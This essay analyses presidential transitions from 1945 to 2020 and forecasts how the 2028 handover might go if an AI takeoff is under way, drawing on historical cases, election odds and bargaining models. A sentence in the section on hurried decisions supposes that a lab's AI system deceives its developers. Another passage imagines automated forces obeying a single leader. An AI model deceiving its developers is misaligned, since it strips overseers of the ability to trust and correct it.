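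Truman received his first full briefing on the atomic bomb 13 days after becoming president. In *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman* (1945), dated 24 April, Stimson asked to discuss "a highly secret matter" and said he had not pressed for a meeting because of the pressure Truman was under. He came the next day with General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the programme to build the bomb. Groves expected each bomb to equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT, according to *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945).

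Stimson's *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945) predicted that the atomic bomb would probably be ready within four months. Most of it was about what would happen afterwards. Stimson wrote that other countries would eventually learn to build the bomb, that a small nation might then conquer a large one within days, and that any system of control would need more intrusive inspections than anyone had yet considered. He did not ask Truman to decide whether to finish the bomb or use it. Truman let the work continue and agreed to set up an advisory group, the Interim Committee, whose first task was to recommend how to use the bomb against Japan.

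By then Roosevelt's government had built the factories, and a bomber unit formed in December 1944 was training to drop the weapon. Stimson wrote in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1947) that he had never heard Roosevelt or any other responsible official suggest that the country should not use it. He was answering critics of the bombings, which gave him a reason to present the decision as uncontroversial, but the Interim Committee's task supports his account.

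Truman still had the legal power to stop, and he made some decisions of his own. He backed Stimson's refusal to let the air force bomb Kyoto. He also wrote in a later note that he had suggested giving Japan a chance to surrender once the bomb had passed its test. The Truman Library (1945) files this note under 18 June, the date of a planning meeting.

Truman never signed an order to use the bomb. A military directive of 25 July, which Stimson approved, allowed the air force to drop the first bomb after about 3 August and any others as soon as they were ready. Some people have mistaken Truman's handwritten instruction to "release when ready" for such an order, but it approved a press statement, as Prologue Magazine's *Release When Ready* (2005) explains. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he ordered the military not to drop another bomb without his express permission.

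Earlier choices therefore meant that the air force would use each bomb when it was ready unless the president stepped in. Truman did so only after the bombs had destroyed two cities. He had been in office for 116 days when the first one fell, during which he had also dealt with Germany's surrender and negotiated with Stalin. More preparation might not have changed his decision, which he defended for the rest of his life, but it would have given him more time to consider alternatives before the people running the programme needed an answer.

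The secret survived Roosevelt's death because Stimson, Groves and the scientists all stayed in their jobs. But in 1945 the new administration could not find the American copy of a secret agreement Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had made in September 1944 to continue their atomic cooperation after the war. Someone had misfiled it, and the British had to send another.

### The proposal to postpone the hydrogen bomb test, 1952

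A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse hydrogen, which can release hundreds of times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. Truman ordered work on one in January 1950. The government planned to test the first full-scale device, code-named Mike, at Enewetak in the Pacific on 1 November 1952, three days before a presidential election in which Truman was not running.

In April 1952 the State Department appointed a panel to advise it on disarmament. Its chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) also list Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, Allen Dulles of the CIA and two others. In May the members agreed to propose postponing the planned hydrogen bomb test, and they later explained why in a paper on its timing.

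Bush took the proposal to the secretary of state, Dean Acheson. Bush testified on 23 April 1954 that he did so because he thought it "utterly improper" to carry out the test just before an election and leave the next president responsible for its consequences (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002).

He also thought the test would end the chance of the only arms agreement that the Soviet Union might accept, a promise by both countries not to test hydrogen bombs. Such a promise would not have needed inspectors, because each side could detect a large explosion from abroad. It would also have been close to a ban on the weapon, because nobody could be sure that a design worked without testing it. But it could prevent hydrogen bombs only if both sides agreed before the first successful test.

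### Why the test went ahead

The argument for a test ban never reached Truman. McGeorge Bundy, who kept the panel's minutes and later became national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that Acheson thought the programme had too much technical and political momentum to be stopped. Truman did hear a separate suggestion to wait until after the election, but he thought waiting would let politics interfere with national security. The defence secretary, Robert Lovett, also opposed a delay.

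Officials saw little connection between the panel's work and the vote. Truman approved the test on 10 September, according to a memorandum by Gordon Dean (1952), the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. That same day, the State Department insisted in *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952) that disarmament must not become a "political football".

Secrecy prevented the panel from seeking support elsewhere. A record from early September (Truman Library, 1952) shows that the panel's members were unsure whether to write a report at all, because they feared journalists would get hold of it. Voters did not know that a test was scheduled for three days before the presidential election.

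Truman privately hoped for a technical reason to delay the test. In late October, the Atomic Energy Commission sent one of its members, Eugene Zuckert, to Enewetak to find out whether a delay was possible. But the forecast for 1 November was good, and the scientists did not know when the wind would next be safe.

Truman's position was partly reasonable, because he remained president until 20 January and news of a postponement, if leaked, could also have affected the election. American presidents have no rule for this situation, but some countries do. Under Australia's caretaker convention, for example, a government avoids major new commitments during an election campaign.

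The strongest reason to wait was that a delay would probably have done little harm. Bundy cites the physicist Herbert York, who calculated that the United States could have matched the Soviet Union even if it had started serious work only after the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test. The United States also had far more atomic bombs. Bundy accepts York's technical argument but doubts that any president could have survived politically if the Soviets had appeared to pull ahead. That objection is weaker against a delay of 80 days, the time between the American test and the inauguration. Nobody asked Stalin about a test ban, so it is unknown whether he would have agreed.

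### What Eisenhower inherited

Dwight Eisenhower learned about the Mike explosion a week after he won the election. Hewlett and Holl's *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* describes how Roy Snapp, the commission's secretary, brought him a top secret letter at a golf club in Georgia. The explosion had been equivalent to more than ten million tons of TNT, about 500 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and had destroyed an island.

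Eisenhower said there was no need "to build enough destructive power to destroy everything". He did not want the commission to tell the Russians anything about the test. The commission offered him a full report on the nuclear stockpile and its own work. He asked for a spoken briefing in New York instead, because he had nowhere to keep secret papers before he moved into the White House. Snapp burned the letter after the meeting.

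Mike weighed 82 tons, far too big for a bomber, and Snapp said a usable weapon was at least a year away. Eisenhower therefore still had time to stop the programme before the military received hydrogen bombs, or to propose limits. After the test, though, he could no longer offer to keep such explosions from ever happening. The Soviet Union tested its own thermonuclear device in August 1953.

The test may also have helped Soviet scientists, because radioactive debris can contain clues to a bomb's design. Bush testified he was sure it had helped them. Researchers writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argue that the fallout may have revealed the key principle, strong compression of the hydrogen fuel. They report that British scientists learned this principle from the debris of a Soviet test in 1955. But Hewlett and Holl note that Mike's cloud stayed over the Pacific for seven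 days, which made samples hard to collect. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet weapons laboratory, also later said its scientists had obtained nothing useful.

The Atomic Energy Commission and its laboratories kept the programme running through the handover. The commission's chairman, Gordon Dean, whom Truman had appointed, could stay until his term ended in June 1953. Oppenheimer's panel finished in January 1953 and left the new administration a report that urged more openness about nuclear weapons.

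Oppenheimer later suffered for his advice, which gave other advisers good reason not to tell a president to wait. The commission suspended his security clearance in December 1953, and at the hearing in 1954 his opponents used the proposal to delay the test against him. Bush told the hearing board that it appeared to be trying a man for his opinions. The commission revoked the clearance that June, and the energy secretary annulled the decision only in December 2022, according to the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*.

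### The transition of 2020

Joe Biden beat Donald Trump in the presidential election on 3 November 2020, and the main news organisations declared him the winner on 7 November. Trump disputed the result. Under the Presidential Transition Act, the incoming team could not get federal money or enter government agencies until the head of the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and supplies, had identified the apparent winner. Emily Murphy, whom Trump had appointed, did so on 23 November. By then the team had lost 20 of the 78 days between the election and the inauguration.

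Those weeks mattered because the vaccine campaign was about to begin. Operation Warp Speed, a federal programme, had ordered doses from several companies before anyone knew whether their vaccines worked. Pfizer announced its first successful results on 9 November, and regulators authorised its vaccine on 11 December. Federal officials knew how many doses to expect and how to ship them, while the states planned most of the work of vaccinating people.

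The disagreements continued after Biden's team gained access. On 4 December Biden said his team had seen no detailed plan for getting the vaccine from its containers into people's arms. Administration officials said they had one. Two weeks later, the Defense Department, which managed much of the delivery, paused its briefings until January. The acting secretary said both sides had agreed to a holiday break, but Biden's team denied it.

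The harm done by the delay is hard to measure. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but fewer than 3 million had received a first dose by then. The new team's late start cannot explain that shortfall, because the Trump administration was still running the programme. The companies kept producing vaccine throughout the dispute. Health workers had given about 16.5 million doses by the inauguration, and the pace kept rising after Biden took over. The late briefings may have slowed the new administration's preparations, but no comparison shows how many lives an earlier start would have saved.

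### January 6

On 6 January 2021 Congress met to count the electoral votes. Trump wanted Vice President Mike Pence, who presided, to reject votes from several states or send them back. Pence refused because he did not believe he had that power. A crowd of Trump's supporters broke into the Capitol and stopped the proceedings for about six hours. Congress resumed that evening and confirmed Biden's victory before four the next morning.

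The transfer succeeded because people in several institutions did their jobs independently. State officials from both parties certified the results, judges rejected nearly all of the more than 60 lawsuits, and Pence and Congress completed the electoral vote count. On 12 January the heads of the armed forces told their troops that Biden would become president.

Trump nevertheless kept all the powers of the presidency until noon on 20 January, including sole authority to order a nuclear strike. If AI had been advancing very fast during those weeks, he could also legally have restricted exports or sent compulsory orders to a lab. Lab leaders might have been unsure who would be president at the end of the month.

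### The reforms of 2022

Congress changed the rules for counting electoral votes and for presidential transitions in the Electoral Count Reform and Presidential Transition Improvement Act, which Biden signed in December 2022.

| Matter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vice president's role in the count | Unclear enough to dispute | Purely ceremonial; no power to reject votes |
| Members needed to raise an objection | One from each chamber | One-fifth of each chamber |
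| Who certifies a state's electors | Rival lists could reach Congress | The governor, or another official named in advance, with fast review in court |
| Help for incoming teams if nobody concedes | Waits for a decision on the apparent winner | Begins for each remaining candidate five days after the election |

The objections of 2021 would probably have failed the new test, because one-fifth of the Senate is 20 members and only around a dozen senators had planned to object. The transition rule would have given Biden's team access about two weeks earlier, and would have given Trump's campaign the same access. Giving both sides access costs little and means no official has to choose a winner while the result is in dispute.

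The law cannot force a reluctant department to share what it knows or an incoming team to accept help. Kamala Harris conceded the day after the 2024 election, but Trump's team took three weeks to sign the agreement that gave it access to the agencies. Congress counted the electoral votes without objection, so the new rules have not yet faced a serious challenge.

### How well these cases fit a takeoff

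The government owned the nuclear weapons programmes. Hewlett and Holl note that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the Atomic Energy Commission to own every nuclear facility and all reactor fuel, so Eisenhower gained control of the laboratories when he took office. A president who took office during an AI takeoff would instead find the best models in private companies, whose leaders would keep their posts.

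The 2020 vaccine programme is a closer match to AI development, because private companies made the vaccines and the government was a customer. Privately owned AI companies would continue their research through a disputed election. But the new president would depend on company leaders to explain what their systems could do, and on departing officials to explain what the government had promised the companies. Much of this information was still secret in 2026, including the framework for new models and the exact terms of Anthropic's commitments. A private understanding between a commerce secretary and a lab could be lost in a handover, as Roosevelt's agreement with Churchill was.

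Each new president also had similar aims to his predecessor. Truman and Roosevelt both wanted to defeat Japan, Eisenhower and Truman both wanted to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, and Biden and Trump both wanted people vaccinated. None of these cases shows what would happen if an outgoing president wanted to race ahead with AI and the incoming president had promised to stop.

Speed would make the same delays much more serious. The last column uses a progress multiplier of 10.

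| Period | Calendar time | Equivalent AI progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Truman taking office to his full briefing | 13 days | About 4 months |
| Election of 2020 to the formal start of the transition | 20 days | More than 6 months |
| Mike test to Eisenhower's inauguration | 80 days | About 2 years and 2 months |

The hydrogen bomb programme also had a natural pause that AI may lack. Engineers needed at least a year to turn Mike into a usable weapon, so a new president could still influence what came next. A lab can put a new model to work on the day it finishes training. Waiting 80 days would also be riskier than it was in 1952, because an equally fast rival could make more than two years of progress in that time. An outgoing president would have a better reason to refuse to wait than Truman had, and the incoming president would have fewer decisions left to make.

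## The 2028 presidential election and the 74 days before inauguration

The next scheduled change of American president is on 20 January 2029, 74 days after the election of 7 November 2028. The Constitution bars Donald Trump from being elected a third time, so a new president is due to take office whichever party wins. If a takeoff is under way by then, the departing president, rather than the president-elect, will hold the government's powers to control it for those 74 days.

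### When a takeoff might begin

A milestone is easier to forecast than a takeoff. The AI Futures Project uses the Automated Coder as its milestone, meaning an AI so good at programming that a leading lab would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In April 2026, Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030.

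The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier largely because AI could do longer programming tasks sooner than it had expected. Kokotajlo now estimates that the length of task AI can handle doubles every four months, instead of the five and a half he assumed before. He also used to think that an Automated Coder would need an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years, but he cut that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At one doubling every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. The project made its dates slightly earlier again in an update after *AI 2040* came out.

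An Automated Coder might be worse than people at choosing which experiments to run, so a takeoff could take months or years longer to reach its fastest stage. If Kokotajlo's median is right, Americans would vote during that period. If Lifland's is right, the takeoff would begin about 18 months into the next presidential term. Herd (2026) writes in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* that the most careful forecasts put much of the probability between 2029 and 2033, which fits Lifland's date better than Kokotajlo's. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in pace is evidence for an early date, but Naam's argument about diminishing returns points to a late takeoff or none.

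### Combining the dates with election odds

To estimate who will be president when a takeoff begins, we can multiply two probabilities:

chance that a takeoff begins in a term × chance that a given party or person holds office in that term

Suppose there is a 45% chance that a takeoff begins before 20 January 2029, a 30% chance that it begins in the following presidential term, and a 25% chance that it begins later or never. These figures are invented, but they lie between those implied by the two medians. For the election, we can use prices from the betting exchange Polymarket. On 18 June 2026, they implied a 58.5% chance of a Democratic win and a 40.5% chance of a Republican one, according to CryptoSlate's *Which party wins 2028 US Presidential Election?* (2026).

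| When the takeoff begins | Chance | Under a Democrat | Under a Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 20 January 2029 | 45% | 0% | 45% |
| 2029 to 2033 | 30% | 17.6% | 12.2% |
| Later or never | 25% | Not estimated | Not estimated |

In this example, a takeoff that begins by January 2033 has about a 76% chance of beginning under a Republican president, even though the Democrats are favourites to win the 2028 election. The timing of the takeoff affects this figure more than the election odds do. For every ten points of probability that a forecaster moves from the next term to the present one, the chance that the takeoff begins under a Democrat falls by about six points.

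The prices also predate the midterms, which probably improved the Democrats' chances. In a Politico poll taken a few days after the midterms, 52% of Americans expected a Democrat to win in 2028 and 28% expected a Republican, according to La Opinión's *Mayoría de estadounidenses cree que un demócrata ganará la presidencia en 2028* (2026). But the share of people who expect a party to win is not the party's probability of winning, so the poll cannot simply replace the market price.

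Simple multiplication assumes that the timing of a takeoff does not affect the vote. A takeoff that visibly began in the summer of 2028 might put people out of work or cause a serious accident, and either could change the result. For takeoffs that start before the election, a more careful forecaster would estimate how likely each party is to win given that a takeoff has begun.

A year-long takeoff that starts at a random time in a four-year cycle has a 30% chance of overlapping with the 74-day handover. It will overlap if it starts during the handover or in the 365 days before it, so the chance is (365 + 74) ÷ 1,461.

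### The contenders and their records on AI

Bettors made Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia the favourite after he won re-election by 18 points in a state that Trump carried in 2024. *New "Jon Ossoff for president" website launches as his 2028 chances surge* (Stevenson, 2026) gives the prices on the exchange Kalshi for Ossoff, Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio on 17 November. The other prices below come from Blaze Media's *Who's running in 2028?* (2026), published five days earlier. Most of the information on the candidates' records on AI comes from one participant's summary in the discussion of Herd's essay.

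| Contender | Chance of becoming president | Record on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Jon Ossoff, Democrat | 18% | Warned in 2023 that AI could destabilise politics and threaten cybersecurity, but might also save lives; wants compulsory screening of DNA orders to hinder bioweapons |
| JD Vance, Republican | 13% | Has read *AI 2027* and expects AI to be very important; favours fast development and has tended to dismiss safety concerns |
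| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Democrat | 9.6% | Proposes a halt to data centre construction until Congress passes worker protections and a system for reviewing models before release; has called AI a bubble |
| Marco Rubio, Republican | 9.2% | Has said little about AI; has long favoured a hard line on China |
| Gavin Newsom, Democrat | 8.4% | Vetoed a California AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a narrower one in 2025 |
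| Ron DeSantis, Republican | 6.2% | Proposed state rules on AI and data centres in 2025 and opposed a federal override of state laws |

Newsom's record is the easiest to judge because he has signed a California law that makes developers of the largest models publish their safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is tiny for a company with tens of billions in revenue. According to Gardels, Newsom opposes a proposed California tax on billionaires but says Democrats need to go beyond "tinkering" with the economy as AI changes it.

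Ocasio-Cortez's bill would slow AI more than anything her rivals have proposed, since it would also stop exports of AI chips to every country that had not adopted similar policies. She is mainly concerned about workers and corporate power, and does not treat AI as a threat to human survival. Vance's record suggests he would oppose slowing AI, though he has publicly changed his mind on other important subjects.

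The race was already uncertain by early December. The Daily Beast's *CNN Data Guru Exposes Vance’s Major Problem* reports that Rubio led Vance by 34% to 30% in CNN's polling average for the Republican nomination. A year earlier, Vance had led by 44% to 4%. Among Democrats, Ossoff says he is not running. According to The New Republic's *A Way-Too-Early Look at the 2028 Democratic Presidential Primary*, it would be surprising if Ocasio-Cortez ran and equally surprising if Pete Buttigieg, the former transportation secretary, or Governor Andy Beshear of Kentucky did not. Buttigieg wrote in 2025 that the country was underreacting to AI. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, another possible candidate, has proposed that the AI industry pay for a fund to help displaced workers and build infrastructure.

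The six people in the table account for only about 64% of the probability, so the next president may well be someone whose views on AI few voters have heard. Nearly three in ten Trump voters in the Politico poll would prefer a candidate who had not worked in the present administration. Such a candidate might feel less bound by the administration's private arrangements with the labs than Vance or Rubio would.

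### Could the primaries decide AI policy?

Herd argues that the most important vote on AI may come in the primaries. He cites a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute in which concern about AI outweighed excitement by three to one, and respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by roughly ten to one. He therefore expects both nominees to sound cautious about AI in the general election, whatever they really think. Voters who want a president who is sincerely concerned would have to choose one in the primaries. Both nominations are open, so campaigners have until the end of 2027 to find such candidates or persuade the existing ones. Once in office, a concerned president could slow development and force labs to adopt safety measures, mostly with powers the executive already has.

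Critics doubt that voters care enough. One participant in the discussion pointed to a poll in which a third of voters named the economy as their main issue, 7% named immigration, and AI did not register. About half either did not care which party handled AI or saw no difference between the parties. Cygnal likewise found that AI came last among the things that drove votes in the midterms.

In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire predicts that AI will be the most important issue in the 2028 election, although he accepts that it played no part in 2024 and was missing from Gallup's list of voters' main concerns. He notes that AI capabilities have been doubling about every four months. Eight more doublings by November 2028 would make the best models about 250 times as capable as those of early 2026, and he expects the resulting job losses and security threats to affect voters personally. In *Everything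 converges in 2028*, Axios also expects candidates who oppose AI to emerge in both parties. Nobody knows how a 250-fold gain in capability would affect how people vote, so these predictions depend on voters noticing serious harm before they choose a candidate.

Herd compares the situation with January 2020, when few people expected governments to act on Covid. He points out that voters' concerns are spread across so many issues that a small shift could make AI as prominent as immigration. But he conceded to his critic that AI would probably not be one of the top two concerns by the primaries, and that he should have made his argument conditional on further progress.

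A president who did care would still face constraints. Friedman argued this about Plan A, and the events of 2026 partly support it. The Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models offline in an evening, but a judge suspended the main orders in the Pentagon dispute within 27 days. A president can therefore interrupt a lab quickly, but would probably need Congress to slow the whole industry for years. Herd's critic added that politicians constantly meet groups convinced their cause matters most, and learn to ignore them. Another participant replied that a president who thought AI might kill his family would act vigorously even if voters were indifferent.

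A president's policy is also hard to predict from campaign speeches, as Trump's turn from deregulation to controls on model releases showed. Governments generally keep more of their promises than people think. A 2017 study by Robert Thomson and colleagues of more than 20,000 campaign pledges in 12 countries found that governing parties often fulfilled most of theirs. But a promise to be careful with AI is so vague that a president could do almost anything without breaking it.

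Herd agrees that campaign talk is unreliable, so he wants voters to look for sincerity before all the candidates start to sound alike. But primary voters have no better way to detect sincerity than anyone else. He hopes that candidates who say they are worried will come to believe it and hire advisers who do. A candidate's past votes, vetoes and laws are a better test, though few of the contenders have much of a record.

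His case is strongest if a takeoff begins well after January 2029. If the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2028, the labs and the present administration will make many of the early decisions. One of his critics would rather campaign now for liability laws and against data centres and surveillance. His argument also implies that the more a president can do about AI alone, the more each party has to fear from losing the election.

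### Why losers accept elections

The political scientist Adam Przeworski explained in *Democracy and the Market* (1991) why parties with the means to resist usually accept defeat. They expect to have a reasonable chance of winning later, and resistance is risky. A simple model uses four quantities:

- *d* is the weight a party puts on the next term compared with the present one, from 0 to 1.
- *p* is its chance of winning each later election if it accepts defeat.
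- *q* is the chance that defiance succeeds and keeps the party in power for good.
- *c* is the cost of defiance, measured in terms of office.

Let one term in office be worth 1. A party that accepts defeat gets nothing this term and has a chance *p* of office in every later term, which is worth:

*p*(*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …) = *dp* / (1 − *d*)

A party that defies the result pays *c*. If it succeeds, it holds office in this term and all later ones, and if it fails, it never holds office again. Defiance is therefore worth:

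*q*(1 + *d* + *d*² + …) − *c* = *q* / (1 − *d*) − *c*

The party accepts defeat if acceptance is worth at least as much as defiance. Multiplying both sides by (1 − *d*) gives:

*dp* ≥ *q* − *c*(1 − *d*)

If *d* is 0.9, the cost needed to deter defiance varies as follows:

| Chance of winning later (*p*) | Chance that defiance works (*q*) | Cost needed, in terms of office |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | None |
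| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | None |

Suppose defying the result gives the losing party a 40% chance of seizing power permanently. If the party has an even chance in later elections, it accepts defeat even when defiance carries no penalty, because accepting is worth 0.45 and defying is worth 0.4. If its later chances fall to one in ten, deterring it takes a penalty equivalent to losing 3.1 terms in office. A 40% chance of seizing power permanently would be extraordinary in the United States today, however, and at 5% even a party with a one-in-ten chance in later elections would accept the result.

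AI could change several of these quantities at once. A winner who used AI to entrench itself would lower the loser's chance of winning later elections, *p*. Automated forces that obeyed one leader would raise that leader's chance of successful defiance, *q*, for the reasons Davidson and colleagues give, and could reduce the cost of defiance, *c*, by weakening resistance. A takeoff might also lower *d*, the weight given to later terms, because the term in which it happened would matter far more than later ones. At a *d* of 0.5, a party with an even chance in later elections and a 40% chance of successful defiance would no longer accept defeat unless defiance cost it at least 0.3 terms.

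The model treats a party as a single person who knows all the odds, never expects them to change and cares only about holding office. Many politicians accept defeat because they believe in democracy, so the model may overestimate the danger. But it would underestimate the danger if the losers also feared prison or financial ruin.

The American record suggests *p* has been high. The party that had lost the previous presidential election won 10 of the 18 elections from 1956 to 2024, or 56%. The crisis of 1860–61 shows what can happen when a losing side expects its influence to keep shrinking. Many white Southerners believed Abraham Lincoln's election would lead to permanent domination by the free states and the end of slavery. Seven states declared that they had left the Union during the handover, which lasted four months at the time. They tried to leave the country rather than seize its government,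 so the case fits the model only loosely.

International evidence also supports this. Przeworski counted 544 changes of power through elections and 577 through coups between 1788 and 2008, and found that peaceful changes became more likely once a country had experienced them. Each return to power may convince losers that they can win again. Wealth could be another explanation. In 1997, Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Rich countries may have more to lose from a fight, which would mean a higher *c*.

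Trump's refusal to accept defeat in 2020 fits the model less well, since his party had a good chance of returning to power and he won the next election himself. But an individual may expect fewer chances than a party and so be less willing to wait. The historical data support the model's general direction, but they do not measure *q* or *c*, so we cannot use them to estimate how close any country is to the point where a loser would resist.

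### Why the parties might fail to strike a bargain

The two parties could fail to agree on how to share control of AI, even though a fight over an election would harm both. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) show why such bargains can fail. A side that is about to become much stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, so the weaker side may prefer to fight while it still can.

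Suppose two sides are dividing benefits worth 100, of which 10 arrive this year and 90 later. The winner of a fight takes everything, and each side loses 10 by fighting. If A has a 60% chance of winning today, fighting now is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A.

If A waits and its chance of winning falls to 20%, a later fight would be worth only 8 to A (20% of 90, minus 10). B can offer A all 10 of this year's benefits, but B will later have no reason to give A more than 8. Peace is therefore worth at most 18 to A, which is less than fighting now, so A fights. If A's chance stayed at 60%, a later fight would be worth 44 and peace could be worth up to 54, so A and B could reach a deal.

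After the 2028 election, the winner might promise to share access to the best models and leave the losing party's organisations alone. The losers would have reason to doubt that promise if they expected AI to make the new administration much more powerful within months. The winner might also suspect the outgoing administration of using its last weeks to gain an advantage.

Fearon and Powell wrote mainly about war, where no court can enforce promises between the two sides. American parties have courts, Congress and the states to enforce theirs, and the balance of power changes slowly during a normal presidency. The theory is therefore relevant only if a takeoff greatly strengthens the presidency before those institutions can respond. Promises that a judge or another branch of government can enforce would be worth much more than a friendly statement from the winner.

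### From 7 November 2028 to 20 January 2029

American law sets every important date in the handover. The last column uses a progress multiplier of 10.

| Date | What happens | Days since the election | AI progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November | Voters choose the electors who elect the president | 0 | None |
| 12 November | Transition help begins for each remaining candidate if nobody has conceded | 5 | 7 weeks |
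| 13 December | Deadline for states to certify their electors | 36 | 1 year |
| 19 December | Electors vote in their states | 42 | 14 months |
| 3 January | The new Congress meets | 57 | 19 months |
| 6 January | Congress counts the electoral votes | 60 | 20 months |
| 20 January, noon | The new president takes office | 74 | 2 years |

If AI progress ran at twice its old pace, close to METR's estimate for Anthropic in 2026, the 74-day handover would contain less than five months of progress at the old pace. A new president could probably cope with that. At ten times the old pace, the president-elect could choose an AI policy in November for systems that would be two years out of date by January.

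If Vance were the Republican candidate and still vice president, he would preside over the count of electoral votes in his own election. Al Gore did this in 2001 and Kamala Harris in 2025, and both announced their own defeats. Under the Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022, the vice president has no power to reject votes.

A close result would make these dates harder to meet. Axios expects a few hundred thousand votes in a handful of states to decide the election, as they did in the last three elections. If no candidate wins a majority of the electors, the House chooses the president, with each state's delegation casting one vote.

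### Hurried decisions and gaps in briefing

Administrations often rush to finish regulations before they leave. A new Congress can cancel many of these by a simple majority, with the new president's signature, but it cannot recall model weights already posted online or chips already shipped abroad. If a takeoff were under way in a president's last weeks, officials could approve releases, sign long contracts with a favoured lab or put AI into weapons and intelligence systems. They might do so because they sincerely believed that their successors would be reckless or too timid.

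An outgoing president might also do too little. If officials learned in December that a lab's new system was deceiving its developers, they might leave the problem to the next administration. The president-elect could ask the lab to pause but could not order it to. If AI progress were ten times as fast as before, waiting from 10 December until the inauguration would allow as much progress as used to take more than a year.

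A 2004 law lets the main nominees request security clearances for their advisers before the election, so some advisers could be ready by November to read the classified model tests and the government's private agreements with labs. But they would still depend on officials to tell them which files mattered. Lab leaders could also brief the president-elect, though each would have an interest in describing their own lab's systems as safe and its rivals' as dangerous.

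### Partisan access to models

The Center for American Progress warns that the administration could make the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to new models and refuse the same status to the Democratic National Committee. The published rules would not require officials to disclose that decision. There is no public evidence that any administration has done this, and a Democratic president could abuse the same power.

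The advantage could continue after election day. In a disputed election, each campaign would have to file lawsuits in several states within days, examine millions of records and persuade the public that its claims were true. A campaign with a much stronger model could do all of this faster. If AI progress were 10 times faster than before, 30 days of early access would put one side's model ahead of the other's by what used to be 300 days of progress.

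A lab could also favour a party without help from the government. Federal law prohibits companies from giving free services to candidates or national party committees, since those services count as contributions. But it would be harder to challenge a company that sold its best model to one campaign at the normal price and found a security reason to refuse the other.

### How companies might time their releases

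A lab that expected the next president to impose stricter rules would have a reason to release a model before 20 January, even if another month of testing would make it safer. If it expected looser rules, it might hold the model back and use it internally in the meantime. Either choice would be legal, and outsiders would find it hard to tell political timing from ordinary product planning.

The government can also influence when models are released. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who blocks one company's model while approving that of a competitor, perhaps one his family has invested in. During a handover, the threat of delay would have less force because it would expire in January, unless the company expected the next administration to continue the delay.

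Labs also have reasons to stay out of elections. In March 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the company would not release anything unless it was confident about how it might affect elections. A delay of a few weeks matters little at the pace of progress before a takeoff, but during a takeoff a lab that waited could fall far behind a rival that did not.

### What lowers the risk

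A president who wanted to stay in power would face a fixed deadline. The term ends at noon on 20 January even if the result is still in dispute, so an incumbent gains nothing legally by delaying the count. If no president has qualified by then, the vice president-elect acts as president. If there is no vice president-elect, the speaker of the House is next in line by law. Soldiers and officials therefore know in advance when they must stop obeying the outgoing president.

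Each state counts its own votes and certifies its own electors, so no single office runs the election. Courts can review disputes quickly under the Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022. To overturn a clear result, a losing candidate would need help from officials in several states as well as in Washington. The armed forces also have a strong tradition of obeying the lawful president, which the service chiefs upheld in January 2021. This protection would weaken if automated systems took over work that now requires soldiers, but they are unlikely to have replaced most of the force by 2028.

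Divided government will provide a check until at least 3 January 2029, because Democrats will control both chambers of Congress and a Republican the executive branch. Committees could demand records of how officials had treated the labs. If a Democrat won the presidency, this check might soon disappear. The day after the midterms, DeSantis predicted that Republicans were very unlikely to win back Congress in 2028 and might have to wait until 2032 for a chance at the Senate, according to Townhall's *Ron DeSantis Surges in Prediction Markets As 2028 Presidential Contender* (2026). Republicans who believed this would estimate a lower *p* for their party in Congress, though it could still win the presidency.

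Most of these checks take days or weeks to work. They are well suited to stopping someone from stealing an election, because that requires a public act by a known date. They would do less to stop a president from privately approving a dangerous training run in December.

### Elections as a safeguard

The dangers of a handover do not justify avoiding one. The handover lasts 74 days, while a reckless or corrupt president could do harm for four years. An election is the normal way to remove such a president without violence. The prospect of defeat can also make leaders more careful, and a campaign gives the opposition a reason to investigate the government and the labs.

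Elections also keep *p* above zero. If a government postponed a vote because AI was moving too fast, its opponents would have good reason to think they might never win again, and the model suggests this would make them more willing to resist. Postponement would also set a bad precedent, since a president could always claim that the next few months were too dangerous for a change of power.

However, an election can remove a bad leader only if voters know enough to recognise one. They may not know what the labs have built, or may find out only after voting. An election can also replace a careful president with a careless one. Both problems are reasons to tell the public more about AI before election day.

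### Making the handover safer

The Center for American Progress proposes disclosure and review rules for restrictions on models. These rules would be especially useful during a handover, when an outgoing president no longer has to worry about voters. Congress could also require the government to treat both nominees alike when deciding who gets early access to a model. The parties would find it easier to agree on this before they knew who would win.

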